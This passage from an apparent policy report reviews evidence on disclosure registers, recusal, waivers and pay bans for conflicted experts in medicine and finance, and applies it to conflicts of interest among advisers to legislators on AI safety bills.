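| Federal extension, 2021 | Nadeem and colleagues | Generic share up 0.23 points |

The percentages from Guo and colleagues come from Medical Xpress's *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns* (2020), and the 4% comes from UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which describes doctors at academic medical centres. The two estimates for Massachusetts differ by a factor of about ten. The teams studied different doctors and drugs, but that hardly seems enough to explain the gap. The smaller estimate is easier to believe, partly because it is close to the federal result and partly because people in Massachusetts would probably have noticed if a law had halved the use of common brand-name drugs. The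 state law also restricted some gifts and meals, so disclosure may not explain the whole decline.

The tiny effect of the 2021 extension may be due to timing. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants already wrote about 85% of their prescriptions for generics, and those who took industry money received about $500 a year on average, compared with $2,700 for doctors.

Chao and Larkin found that prescribing changed before Massachusetts released any data. Li, Wu and colleagues likewise found the clearest decline after companies had begun recording payments but before anyone could look them up. Patients reacting to the data therefore can't have caused these changes. Doctors seem to have changed their behaviour because they expected the payments to become public, perhaps to avoid looking biased.

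Chao and Larkin attribute most of the effect to doctors who had prescribed a lot of brand-name drugs before the law. Yet UCLA Anderson Review reports that doctors who received the most money showed no significant change. Both findings can be true if many of the heavy prescribers took little money or stopped taking it. But the review's headline calls high prescribers "unaffected", which is hard to reconcile with the paper. Chao and Larkin think eliminating these conflicts completely might take a ban.

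Fewer prescriptions also don't prove that the advice improved. Generic prescriptions fell in Massachusetts too, although makers of generics seldom pay doctors. Guo and colleagues suggest that doctors had become more careful about over-diagnosis, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed.

### Finding undeclared interests

Investigators have used the register more than patients have. Cheng and colleagues report that the US Justice Department relied on it in at least three major lawsuits. They also cite a 2020 settlement in which the device maker Medtronic paid more than $9.2 million over allegations of improper payments to a South Dakota neurosurgeon.

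Researchers can also use registers to check what people declare about themselves. Chhabra, Madan and Tichansky (2025), in *Disclosure of Conflict of Interest at a Professional Surgical Society Annual Meeting*, compared surgeons' declarations with Open Payments, expecting those who left something out to have only minor ties. *Potential conflict of interest of SAGES annual meeting presentations* (2026) covered 683 authors from the same society's 2023 and 2024 meetings and found 82 who had declared nothing despite ties that met its definition of significant.

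Of the 165 authors with significant ties, half had declared nothing. Of those who did make a declaration, 45% had left out a company that appeared in the register. The paper presents the overall result as fairly good because 88% of authors had disclosed appropriately, but most of those authors had no significant ties to disclose. Some of the omissions may be innocent, since people forget payments and companies make mistakes, but nobody would have noticed them from the declarations alone.

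Doctors who advise the government may be even less forthcoming. A study cited by the Association of Health Care Journalists found that doctors almost never mentioned their industry ties when commenting on what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, should cover. Their role is closely similar to that of an AI expert who comments on a bill.

Undeclared ties matter most in fields where nearly everyone has them. In a summary in *Abstracts of the 2024 Canadian Association of Medical Oncologists Annual Scientific Meeting*, Elsolh, Sikka and Hotte reported payments from the drugs' makers in 528 of 656 author entries across 25 trials of a class of cancer drugs. In such a field, readers learn little from being told that an author has "industry ties". They need to know which company paid and how much.

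### What a register would add for AI advisers

A witness's own statement contains only what the witness remembers, considers relevant and is willing to admit. If AI companies and funders had to report their payments to policy advisers, committee staff could check the statement against those reports before a hearing. They could also learn about an adviser's interests without the social pressure of a face-to-face disclosure.

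Legislative staff might use such a register more than patients use Open Payments, because a committee hears from only a handful of witnesses at a time and checking their backgrounds can be part of a staff member's job. Kanter and Loewenstein recommend that informed intermediaries, such as health plans, interpret the payments for patients. Staff and reporters could do the same for legislators, provided the entries show which policies would benefit each payer.

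An AI laboratory can report whom it pays and which employees hold its equity, but it doesn't know everyone who buys its stock through a broker, so advisers would still have to declare those holdings themselves. A register that copied the exemption for companies without a product on the market would miss some of the largest potential gains, such as a founder's stake in a young testing firm. A list of company payments would also miss funders' conflicts of interest unless philanthropic donors reported their grants to advisers and their own holdings in AI companies.

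Annual publication is too slow for legislation. A payment that a doctor receives in January appears in Open Payments nearly 18 months later, by which time a legislature could have debated and passed an AI bill. A witness's statement would have to cover payments too recent to appear in the register.

Headlines about a few advisers with huge stakes could also make legislators distrust everyone who works on AI safety, including people with no stake. Kanter and Loewenstein suggest that doctors who refuse payments should be able to have a third party certify that they do. An AI register could likewise include advisers who have been checked and found to have no relevant interests, so that staff don't have to guess what a missing name means.

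The medical evidence suggests that a register would mainly discourage small benefits, such as paid dinners and modest consulting fees, rather than a founder's large shareholding. Kanter and Loewenstein warn that an easy remedy can weaken support for a stronger one. Legislators who had just set up a register might think they had already dealt with the founder's conflict of interest.

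## Recusal and exclusion on medical expert panels

A legislature could publish the founder's stake and also keep the founder out of decisions that affect it. Drug regulators and medical societies already do something similar with their panels of outside experts, many of whom have worked for the companies whose products they judge. Records of these panels show how members with conflicts of interest voted and what happened when some of them had to step aside.

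### How far interests go with conclusions

Recusal can reduce bias only if people with a conflict of interest reach different conclusions from people without one. Two reviews for Cochrane, a network that pools the results of medical research, measured the difference. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other sponsors. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) combined 21 studies of documents that recommend treatments.

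| Favourable to the product | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results of industry-sponsored studies | 1.27 | 1.17–1.37 |
| Conclusions of industry-sponsored studies | 1.34 | 1.19–1.51 |
| Guidelines with financial conflicts | 1.26 | 0.93–1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports with financial conflicts | 1.20 | 0.99–1.45 |
| Opinion pieces with financial conflicts | 2.62 | 0.91–7.55 |
| Narrative reviews with financial conflicts | 1.20 | 0.97–1.49 |
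| All four kinds of document together | 1.26 | 1.09–1.44 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that favourable results were 27% more common in industry-sponsored studies. The interval gives the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data. For each kind of document on its own, that range includes 1, which would mean no difference. Only the combined figure clearly shows a difference, and Nejstgaard and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance.

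The industry-sponsored studies did no worse than the others on the standard checks of method, and more of them had satisfactory blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often. Lundh and colleagues infer an industry bias that the standard checks do not detect. Readers who followed Drazen's advice to judge a trial without regard to who paid for it could therefore miss the bias too.

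These figures don't show that the money caused the difference, since companies may back the more promising drugs and hire doctors who already like them. In 15 of the 21 studies that Nejstgaard and colleagues reviewed, the documents might also have differed in other ways, such as in the drugs they covered. Recusal removes a bias if payments changed the experts' minds, but if companies hired experts who already agreed with them, it removes sincere opinions and may make the panel less representative of the profession.

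A panel's conclusions can also vary with its members' professions. Guidelines with radiologists among their authors were about twice as likely to recommend routine breast cancer screening, but the comparison covered only 12 guidelines and the difference could be due to chance.

### Votes at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults committees of outside experts about some drugs before making its own decision. Members usually vote in public, so researchers can compare their votes with their declared interests.

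*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. The study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA over disclosure. At 73% of the meetings, at least one voting participant had declared a conflict. Committee members recused themselves only 22 times, in about 1% of their appearances, and the transcripts include a reason for only four of those recusals.

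Lurie and colleagues found 76 meetings with a usable vote on a specific product. They recounted the votes without the conflicted members at the 43 meetings where at least one voter had a conflict. Excluding those members made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, more favourable at eight and no different at four, but it never changed the outcome. Many votes weren't close, and 34 of the 76 were unanimous. If three supporters are excluded from a 10–3 vote, for example, the result is still 7–3 in the drug's favour.

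Recusal might still have made a difference, because a recount removes the conflicted members' votes but not their influence on colleagues. The study tested for this influence and found that committees with more conflicted members were no more favourable to the drug, but it had few meetings to analyse. Its sample also excluded a 2005 meeting on three COX-2 inhibitors, a type of painkiller. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes for the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members' votes, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

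Lurie and colleagues found that, in individual votes, members with any conflict were 10% more likely to support the drug. The effect was clearest among members with ties to a competitor, even though they would seem to have a reason to oppose the drug. The researchers ran 100,000 simulations in which these members voted like their unconflicted colleagues at the same meeting. The simulations predicted about 30 votes for the drugs, but the members had cast 36. The researchers found no clear effect among members with ties to the drug's maker, though only 11 meetings had usable data on them. They suggest that the FDA may already have screened out the people with the most serious ties to the maker, or that people who work for any drug company may tend to view the industry favourably.

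Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) analyzed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial interests were in the drug's maker were more likely to vote in its favor than members with no ties, but members with interests in both the maker and its competitors were not. The effect was strongest among people who had served on an advisory board for the maker alone. According to The Upshot's *Doctors’ Magical Thinking About Conflicts of Interest* (2014), the study found that members overall had a 52% chance of voting in the maker's favor, compared with 63% for those with a financial interest only in that company and 84% for those who had advised only that company.

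The difference between one tie and many has several possible explanations. A consultant who works for rival companies gains less by favouring either one, much as equal commissions cancel out in Inderst and Ottaviani's model. Several companies may also seek out the same person for their expertise. Someone who advises a single company may have believed in its drug from the start or become loyal to it. Votes alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the experts and the companies chose each other.

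Interests can cancel out, if at all, only when the companies want opposite things from the decision. Someone with shares in three rival AI laboratories has little reason to favour one of them for a government contract. But if a law would impose the same costs on all three, that person has a reason to oppose it, and the extra holdings make the conflict larger.

### Experts who inform but do not vote

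Full recusal deprives a panel of the expert's knowledge, so some medical panels use partial recusal, which bars conflicted members only from voting. The American College of Chest Physicians tried this for the ninth edition of its guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. Specialists in research methods led each chapter. Experts with a conflict could help prepare and interpret the evidence but were not supposed to take part in final decisions on recommendations related to their conflict. The policy treated intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones.

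Of the guidelines' 628 recommendations, nine were controversial enough to go to a vote at a final conference. The organisers told members repeatedly and forcefully not to vote where they had a conflict, but the voting was anonymous. Neumann, Akl and colleagues (2013), in *Low anonymous voting compliance with the novel policy*, used a survey and members' public declarations to estimate how many complied. All 14 conflicted members abstained on one question, but on seven others the share who abstained ranged from one in 19 to one in three.

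Neumann and colleagues tested whether the ineligible votes mattered by assuming the worst case, that all of them had gone to the winning side. In that case, they could have decided two of the eight recommendations. One was about preventing clots after orthopaedic surgery, and the other was about which type of drug to use for treatment.

Partial recusal may still have improved the guidelines. Participants' accounts suggest that putting methods specialists in charge may have mattered more than the voting rule, because it changed who summarised the evidence before the vote. The methods specialists liked the policy more than the clinical experts did, although six of the ten clinical experts interviewed had become more favourable to it by the end.

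Other panels make it easier to see who abstained, so members who break a recusal rule at least risk being noticed. *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients With Lower Extremity Peripheral* (2016), an American guideline on artery disease in the legs, lists the sections on which each member did not vote. Its vice chair, who had ownership interests in two companies, did not vote on six sections. A German guideline on throat cancer, *Evidence-based guideline diagnosis, treatment, prevention and aftercare of oropharyngeal and hypopharyngeal carcinoma*, records that its two coordinators abstained on the parts where they had conflicts.

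On Israel's vaccine committee, a member who runs a trial of a vaccine may present data on it but may not join the discussion or vote, according to *The National Immunization Technical Advisory Group in Israel*. If the committee is considering another vaccine from the same manufacturer, that member may join the discussion but not vote. The committee publishes full minutes that name each speaker.

Many panels have weaker practices. *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines* found recusals in only four of 39 heart and lung guidelines, none of them for an intellectual conflict. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines and the Biomedical Industry* looked at 41 organisations that said they required most guideline committee members to be free of conflicts. Twenty-five of them had issued a guideline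 in which most committee members declared financial ties to industry.

Experts who sit out a vote can also keep their influence in other ways. In Lurie and colleagues' data, one FDA committee member had to step aside because he had invented a competing product, but he then spoke at the same meeting's public hearing, where he disclosed the conflict. The lead author of the chest physicians' eighth edition had a restricted role in the ninth because of his conflicts. Within months he was the first author of a Canadian guide on the same subject that Pfizer partly funded. *Venous thromboembolism prophylaxis may cause more harm than benefit* accuses that guide of exaggerating the benefits of a clot-preventing drug.

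Rules for panel members also tend not to cover the people who testify before the panel. PharmaVoice, a trade publication, reports an analysis of 1,481 public testimonies at FDA committee meetings over nine years, in which 43% came from speakers who disclosed a conflict. The FDA encourages these speakers to disclose conflicts but can't require it. Even members who represent the public may have indirect ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) points out that the FDA has paid less attention to representatives who are active in advocacy groups that drug companies fund. A form that covers only a person's own income would miss this funder-level conflict.

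### Lost expertise and waivers

In 2005 an FDA committee met to consider whether the diabetes drug muraglitazar damaged the heart and blood vessels. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist was excluded for a conflict of interest. This removed a possible bias but left the committee without the specialist it most needed.

This problem is more severe for rare diseases. Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committee Reboot (Part II)* asks whether the FDA should exclude a doctor who helped run a drug's trial if she is one of the few people in the world who know the disease. AI safety could have similar shortages of experts. If only a few people have tested a certain kind of model for a certain danger, most of them may have done so for the company that built it.

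US law allows an agency to grant a waiver that lets a conflicted adviser take part if it decides that the need for the adviser outweighs the conflict, or that the interest is too small to affect the adviser's work. *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes a committee member who held between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing companies that a January 2025 meeting could affect. The FDA granted a waiver, partly because the stock made up less than 5% of the member's investments outside real estate.

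That test compares the stake with the adviser's wealth, which makes sense if the worry is how much the money matters to the person. But it would let a very rich adviser hold a large stake. Someone with $100 million in other investments could hold $5 million in an AI company and still have only about 5% of their wealth in it.

Waivers are easy to overuse, and Congress capped them in 2007. Studies that GAO reviewed link the cap to a decline in waivers from late 2008. Congress lifted the cap in 2012, but waivers stayed rare. Between zero and almost 4% of meeting participants had one each year from 2015 to 2024. The need for waivers differs between fields. From June 2018 to September 2024, the FDA's cancer drug committee received 24 waivers, while nine of its other drug committees received none.

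A panel can exclude experts with conflicts and still have enough members. Across 17 meetings on opioid painkillers and related drugs between 2018 and 2025, the FDA issued 496 invitations to committee members and recorded 15 recusals, about 3%. Lurie and colleagues found that seven of the 16 committees they studied had kept their conflict rates at or below 20%, and took this as a sign that an agency can find experts with few or no conflicts if it makes the effort. That is encouraging for broad subjects, but it doesn't help much when very few people have the expertise to answer a question.

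The FDA's decisions about conflicts of interest are harder to defend because the agency doesn't explain them. Until 2019, its website had guidance with a ten-step procedure for judging conflicts and waivers. The agency withdrew the guidance to update it and had not published a replacement by March 2026. GAO notes that, as a result, the public cannot tell whether the FDA treats similar cases alike.

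### The dismissal of the vaccine committee

In June 2025, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which recommends which vaccines Americans should receive. His department said it removed them to restore public trust (HHS, 2025). In a newspaper article, Kennedy gave "persistent conflicts of interest" as a reason and called the committee "little more than a rubber stamp for any vaccine", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*.

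CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* pointed out that Kennedy's statement on the dismissal did not identify conflicts among the members he removed. Kennedy also claimed that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts. Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, say he based this on a congressional report from 2000 about a single vaccine. Think Global Health instead traces the number to a 2009 audit of forms that members of all the advisory bodies at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had submitted in 2007. The audit looked at omissions on the forms, which do not necessarily indicate conflicts.

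Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie checked the charge against the department's own database of members' disclosures. The average share of the committee's voting attendees who had reported a conflict fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024, or fewer than one person at a typical meeting. Most of the reported ties were research funding. Since 2016, consulting fees, stock and royalties had affected less than 1% of attendees.

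Members reported their own interests, so the database doesn't show any they left out. Some entries describe past relationships or ties that the committee's rules did not count as conflicts, which would make the reported rates too high. The long decline mostly describes people other than the 17 dismissed members, since the Biden administration had appointed 13 of them in 2024, according to Good Morning America. The figures also can't rule out that members were too favourable to vaccines for reasons other than money. But Kennedy accused members of conflicts of interest, and his own department's records contain little support for that charge.

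Kennedy's complaint would have been much stronger in 2000. Conflicts had fallen by almost 90% since then, but the committee still faced the accusation. A panel can remove most of its conflicts and still not be believed, just as a senator in the cheap-talk model gains little from a genuine sale of shares if she doubts it.

It is unclear whether the dismissal restored trust. In an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA*, the former members objected to Kennedy's claim that trust had eroded and described their committee as one of the most stringent and transparent in the federal government. Polls taken afterwards can't isolate the effect of the dismissal, because the administration had also just changed its advice on COVID vaccines without the committee's usual public deliberations. If people who believed the charge of widespread conflicts had more trust after the dismissal, the increase would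 have been unwarranted, because removing members with few financial ties could not have made the advice much less financially biased. Whether the new committee deserved trust would depend on whom Kennedy chose and how they weighed the evidence.

### A decision, a substitute and a judge

Recusal works best when it is clear which decision the person must stay out of, as it is when a committee votes on one drug or a guideline is divided into numbered sections. A bill is harder to divide. An engineer who stays out of the discussion of a testing clause could still help write the definition of a "large model", which determines who has to run the tests. Informal advisers have no vote to give up, so they would have to refuse to answer questions on certain subjects, and only the staffer asking would know if they answered anyway. After what happened in the chest physicians' anonymous votes, it would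 be unwise to rely on instructions that nobody can check.

A panel that recuses an expert also has to replace that expert's knowledge, because losing it can do more harm than the expert's bias, as in the cheap-talk example. FDA staff can recuse a member with or without looking for a substitute, and the muraglitazar meeting shows the risk of not having one. When no equally informed expert is available, the chest physicians' use of methods specialists suggests an easier option. A legislative committee could have a statistician or security researcher with no stake in the outcome write the evidence summary, and let the conflicted engineer answer that person's questions.

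The person who decides which interests disqualify an adviser should have no stake in what the adviser recommends. An independent, anonymous committee judged the conflicts of the panel behind a guideline on milk allergy, according to *World Allergy Organization (WAO) Diagnosis and Rationale for Action against Cow's Milk*. Kennedy, by contrast, judged a committee whose recommendations he had publicly attacked. A legislator sponsoring an AI testing bill would be in a position similar to Kennedy's if asked to decide whether to disqualify a testing company's founder who supports the bill and a chip maker's economist who opposes it. Publishing the criteria for disqualification before choosing witnesses would make it harder to exclude only one of them.

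## Bans on conflicted pay, divestment and unpaid posts in finance and government

Recusal removes the adviser from the decision but leaves the interest in place. Financial regulators have more often let advisers keep advising and tried to address the interest itself, by banning certain kinds of pay or requiring advisers to disclose them. These rules took effect on known dates and often covered only some firms or products, so researchers can compare advice given with and without them. Governments that make officials sell their shares have the same aim, but there is much less evidence on whether this improves their judgement.

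### How investors read conflicted ratings

Stock analysts at brokerage firms advise clients to buy, hold or sell shares in companies. Many work for banks that also earn fees from those companies by selling new shares for them, which is called underwriting. An analyst whose bank underwrites a company's shares is "affiliated" with that company and has a reason to rate it generously.

*Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2004) studied about 121,000 analyst ratings of companies on the New York Stock Exchange from 1993 to 2002. Fewer than 5% were "sell" or "strong sell". On a scale from 1 (strong sell) to 5 (strong buy), ratings from unaffiliated analysts averaged 3.76, and those from affiliated analysts averaged about a quarter of a point higher.

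The researchers then measured whether buyers or sellers were in more of a hurry than usual when a rating came out. They treated trades below $20,000 as coming from individuals and trades above $50,000 as coming from institutions. The table shows the reactions to unaffiliated analysts.

| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought, about twice as strongly |
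| Buy | No clear reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No clear reaction |
| Sell or strong sell | Sold | Sold |

Large traders treated every positive or neutral rating as one level lower, much as the senator in the cheap-talk model subtracts the engineer's bias. They discounted "buy" and "strong buy" further if the analyst was affiliated. Small traders took the ratings literally and reacted to positive ones the same way whether or not the analyst was affiliated.

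Small traders may not have known which banks did business with which companies. But as Malmendier and Shanthikumar point out, anyone who follows ratings can see that analysts almost never recommend selling, and small traders did not correct for that either.

An investor who took affiliated analysts' ratings literally would have trailed the market by 17.8% over the next year, compared with 4.5% for unaffiliated analysts' ratings. Some of this gap seems to come from the companies involved, since affiliated analysts mostly cover companies that have recently issued shares, and such shares tend to do badly. Among recent issuers alone, following affiliated advice returned 11.5% over a year and following unaffiliated advice returned 13.8%. Buying all of the recent issuers without any advice returned 15.8%.

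Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, reached a more reassuring conclusion. They found that prices and trading volumes responded to rating changes as if the market accounted for the conflicts, even during the late-1990s bubble, and that a stock's performance over the following year was unrelated to the size of the analyst's conflict. The two studies are easier to reconcile on prices, since large traders could have kept prices roughly right while individuals still overpaid by following advice they should have discounted. They disagree about whether conflicted advice led to worse returns.

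The contrast between large and small traders is more useful for thinking about legislators than the market average is. Large investors specialise, learn within months whether a rating was good, and lose clients if they keep trusting bad ones. A senator may have specialist staff, but seldom gets that kind of feedback on advice about AI risk.

### What the Global Settlement changed

In April 2003, ten large US brokerages settled charges that their investment bankers had pressured analysts to publish misleading research. Two more firms settled on similar terms in 2004. GAO's *Securities Research* (2012) describes these agreements, known as the Global Settlement. The firms paid more than $1.4 billion and had to physically separate research from investment banking. They could no longer base an analyst's pay, even indirectly, on investment banking revenue or bankers' opinions of the analyst. The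 settlement also barred analysts from helping to win banking business and bankers from helping to decide which companies analysts covered.

The securities industry's self-regulatory bodies also adopted rules for all brokerages, but these were weaker in some respects. For example, they banned pay based on specific banking deals, whereas the settlement banned any link between pay and banking revenue.

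Analysts' ratings became much less optimistic. At one point in 2000, "buy" ratings outnumbered "sell" ratings by 35 to 1, and by June 2003 the ratio had fallen to 3 to 1. But the decline began in mid-2000, before any of the new rules, as the dot-com bubble was bursting. Comparing affiliated analysts with unaffiliated ones is therefore more informative, because both groups experienced the same crash.

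Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, made that comparison with ratings from late 2000 to the end of 2004. After the reforms, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue an optimistic rating, but they were still reluctant to issue a pessimistic one.

The ratings also became less informative overall. Optimistic ratings became more informative because they were rarer, but neutral and pessimistic ratings became less so. The cheap-talk model predicts an overall increase, since a less biased adviser should be able to give more detailed advice. One possible reason for the decline is that many brokerages switched from five-level to three-level scales when the rules came in. Other studies that GAO reviewed had mixed results on whether ratings became more informative or more profitable to follow, so the evidence that the reforms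 reduced bias is stronger than the evidence that they made ratings more useful.

Larocque (2017), in *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias*, summarises a later study with Shane Corwin and Michael Stegemoller that covers 1998 to 2009 and counts more kinds of banking relationship, including merger advice and help with issuing debt. Affiliation bias fell by as much as 81% at the 12 banks in the settlement. At large banks outside the settlement, subject only to the industry-wide rules, affiliated analysts remained strongly biased.

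The 12 banks had stricter rules than the others, and regulators had just investigated and fined them. Larocque and her co-authors emphasise the higher expected cost of publishing biased research. If they are right, a rule that separates advisers from the money may do little unless people expect it to be enforced. The study can't show how well the same rules would have worked at a bank with no reason to fear punishment.

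It also shows that the remaining bias at the 12 banks came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while the analysts who gradually replaced them showed none. This fits the laboratory finding that bias can outlast the incentive that caused it, though the longer-serving analysts may also have had long-standing relationships with the companies they rated. At the other banks, both longer-serving and new analysts were biased.

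Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of analysts' top picks, which found that recommendations improved for institutional investors but not for retail investors.

The US securities regulator, the SEC, consented in December 2025 to lifting the settlement's special restrictions, and a court approved the change (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, warned that this could corrupt analysts again, and was especially concerned about losing the rule that a chaperone sit in on every communication between analysts and bankers. Cook, who runs FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. He argues that FINRA's current rules cover more than 250 other firms and still keep bankers away from analysts' pay and draft reports. He also notes that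 in 2014 analysts at several settlement firms broke the rules on soliciting business despite the special restrictions.

Larocque's data end in 2009, and FINRA's current rule dates from 2015, so her results don't settle this argument. They do give a reason to check whether the bias returns instead of assuming that a written rule will prevent it.

A company that sells AI safety tests and also advises legislators could copy part of the settlement by not tying its policy team's pay to winning customers. That could work for salaried employees, but it would not remove a founder's conflict of interest, because the founder's shares rise in value with the company's sales whichever department advises legislators.

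### One visible commission in India

Pay rules can also fail because they cover too little. In *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2013) sent people trained to pose as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents sold term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, and whole life insurance, which adds a savings plan and earns the agent much more commission. The researchers calculated that a term policy combined with an ordinary savings account could be worth more than six times as much to the customer as a whole life policy. In 60 pilot visits by customers who needed term insurance, agents recommended it only 9% of the time.

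On July 1, 2010, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, a kind of whole life insurance that invests the savings in shares. Agents already had to disclose the total charges, so the only new information for customers was how much of those charges went to the agent.

The supposed customers asked about unit-linked policies before and after the rule took effect. In a typical week, agents recommended such a policy in 80% to 90% of visits before the rule and 40% to 65% after it. The drop was 25 percentage points, or 19 after adjusting for differences in the agents and locations. Agents switched to ordinary whole life policies, which also paid high commissions that they still did not have to disclose, and were no more likely than before to recommend term insurance.

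Anagol and colleagues urge some caution, because the visits after the change involved more agents from the state-owned insurer and took place in different kinds of venue. But the fall was sudden, and it also appeared when only agents for government-owned insurers were counted. The agents disliked having to reveal the commission. A rule that covered every policy might have improved their advice, but Anagol and colleagues could not test that.

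A disclosure form that asks AI advisers only about shares would leave a similar loophole. A company that wanted to reward an adviser would have every reason to offer stock options, a consulting contract or a stake in an investment fund instead. A list of banned or reportable interests therefore has to include the obvious substitutes for shares.

The Indian experiments also found a bias that disclosing commissions would not reveal. The researchers randomly varied which product customers needed and which product customers said they had heard was good. Agents followed a customer's mistaken belief as readily as the customer's actual need, even when correcting the mistake would have earned them a larger commission. Contradicting customers probably risked losing the sale. An AI expert who wants to keep advising a senator has a similar reason to agree with the senator, whether or not the expert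 owns any shares.

Competition helped a little. When customers who needed term insurance but favoured whole life said another agent had recommended whole life, the new agent was about 10% more likely to recommend term insurance. But agents usually recommended it alongside whole life, so they still collected the larger commission.

### Britain's commission ban

Britain went further with the Retail Distribution Review, a set of rules for investment advice that mostly took effect at the end of 2012. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, says the reforms banned commission as payment for advice, raised advisers' minimum qualifications and changed how they disclosed their charges. Clients who had been paying for advice through the price of the product now had to pay for it openly.

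The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that companies whose products had paid little or no commission could now compete on more equal terms. Most advisers had reached the new minimum qualifications, and a growing number were exceeding them. Advisers' charges had probably risen for at least some clients. These findings suggest that advisers had less reason to favour one product over another, but they do not directly measure whether clients got more suitable advice. The reforms also took effect together, so better training might explain any improvement.

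Critics of such bans worry that people will go without advice if they have to pay for it visibly. Professional Adviser's *FCA concedes RDR has led clients to question value of advice* reports that the regulator saw "little evidence" of a significant fall in the availability of advice. The regulator also found that some clients, on learning what they had been paying, decided, perhaps sensibly, that the advice was not worth the money.

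Later figures can't show how many people the ban itself discouraged from getting advice, because they start in 2017, more than four years after it. Ellis's *FAMR evaluation* reports that the number of British adults who had received financial advice rose from 3.1 million in 2017 to about 4.1 million. Yet of the 14 million adults with more than £10,000 to invest, only 17% received regulated advice and half had no support. In Professional Paraplanner's *FCA review states RDR/FAMR failing to hit advice targets*, 67% of people thought they did not need advice, while about 15% mentioned problems with access.

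Legislators rarely pay outside advisers, so a ban on industry-funded advice would affect them differently from clients of financial advisers. British clients who lost access to commission-funded advice could pay a fee for the same service, but a state senator with a small staff and no budget for experts might just get less advice, and might then rely more on lobbyists, whom the ban would not cover. Anyone proposing such a ban therefore has to consider who else would pay for the advice.

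### Advisers who follow their own bad advice

Commission bans rest on the assumption that advisers know what is better for their clients but recommend something else because of how they are paid. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) tested this by looking at how Canadian financial advisers invested their own money. Critics of the industry blame commissions when advisers trade often, chase funds that have recently done well and prefer expensive, actively managed funds, but the advisers in the study made the same mistakes in their personal accounts.

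Linnainmaa and colleagues matched 3,276 advisers' own portfolios with those of about 488,000 clients, using data from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013. The advisers' funds charged an average of 2.43% a year and the clients' funds 2.36%. After fees, both groups trailed comparable passive investments by about three percentage points a year. Advisers who chased returns for themselves tended to have clients who did too.

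Several findings suggest that advisers do not buy bad funds as a sales tactic, so they can tell clients "I own this myself". Clients could see an adviser's portfolio only if the adviser chose to show it to them. Advisers kept investing the same way after they left the industry, when they had no clients to persuade. The average adviser would also have earned more by copying the clients' portfolios, which is hard to explain if advisers knew the funds they bought were bad.

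The advisers don't seem to have learned these habits from earning commissions either, because the researchers found no systematic change in how they traded between the time before they joined the industry and the time they left. In this sample, the advisers' beliefs seem to have come before the commissions, whereas the worry about AI shares is that years of owning them gradually change what an adviser believes.

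The result does not rule out harm from commissions. *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), an earlier version of the study, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. Linnainmaa and colleagues acknowledge that a company could respond to bad incentives by hiring people who sincerely believe in expensive funds, which would be a case of the "industrial selection" that Bak-Coleman and colleagues described in technology research. Linnainmaa and colleagues doubt that this explains their data, because the advisers they studied were more like franchisees than employees. Canadian financial firms gave one of the three authors money for the research, and the main finding suits that industry better than the opposite result would. The paper discloses this funding, but the evidence reviewed so far shows how hard it is for readers to decide what to do with such a disclosure.

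Removing an interest doesn't correct an adviser's sincere errors. Suppose that two safety tests a year would be right, but the engineer who advises a senator honestly overestimates the danger and thinks three are necessary. Owning shares in a testing company pushes the engineer's recommendation up to four. Selling the shares lowers it to three at best, because the engineer still overestimates the danger.

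Selling the shares could even make the advice worse. If the engineer had honestly underestimated the danger and thought one test was enough, owning the shares might have led them to recommend two, the correct number. That would be luck, and no reason to keep the shares, but it shows that advice can be free of conflicts and still be wrong. A senator who stops checking an adviser's reasoning because the adviser has divested is making the same mistake as a Canadian client would by trusting a fund because their adviser owned it.

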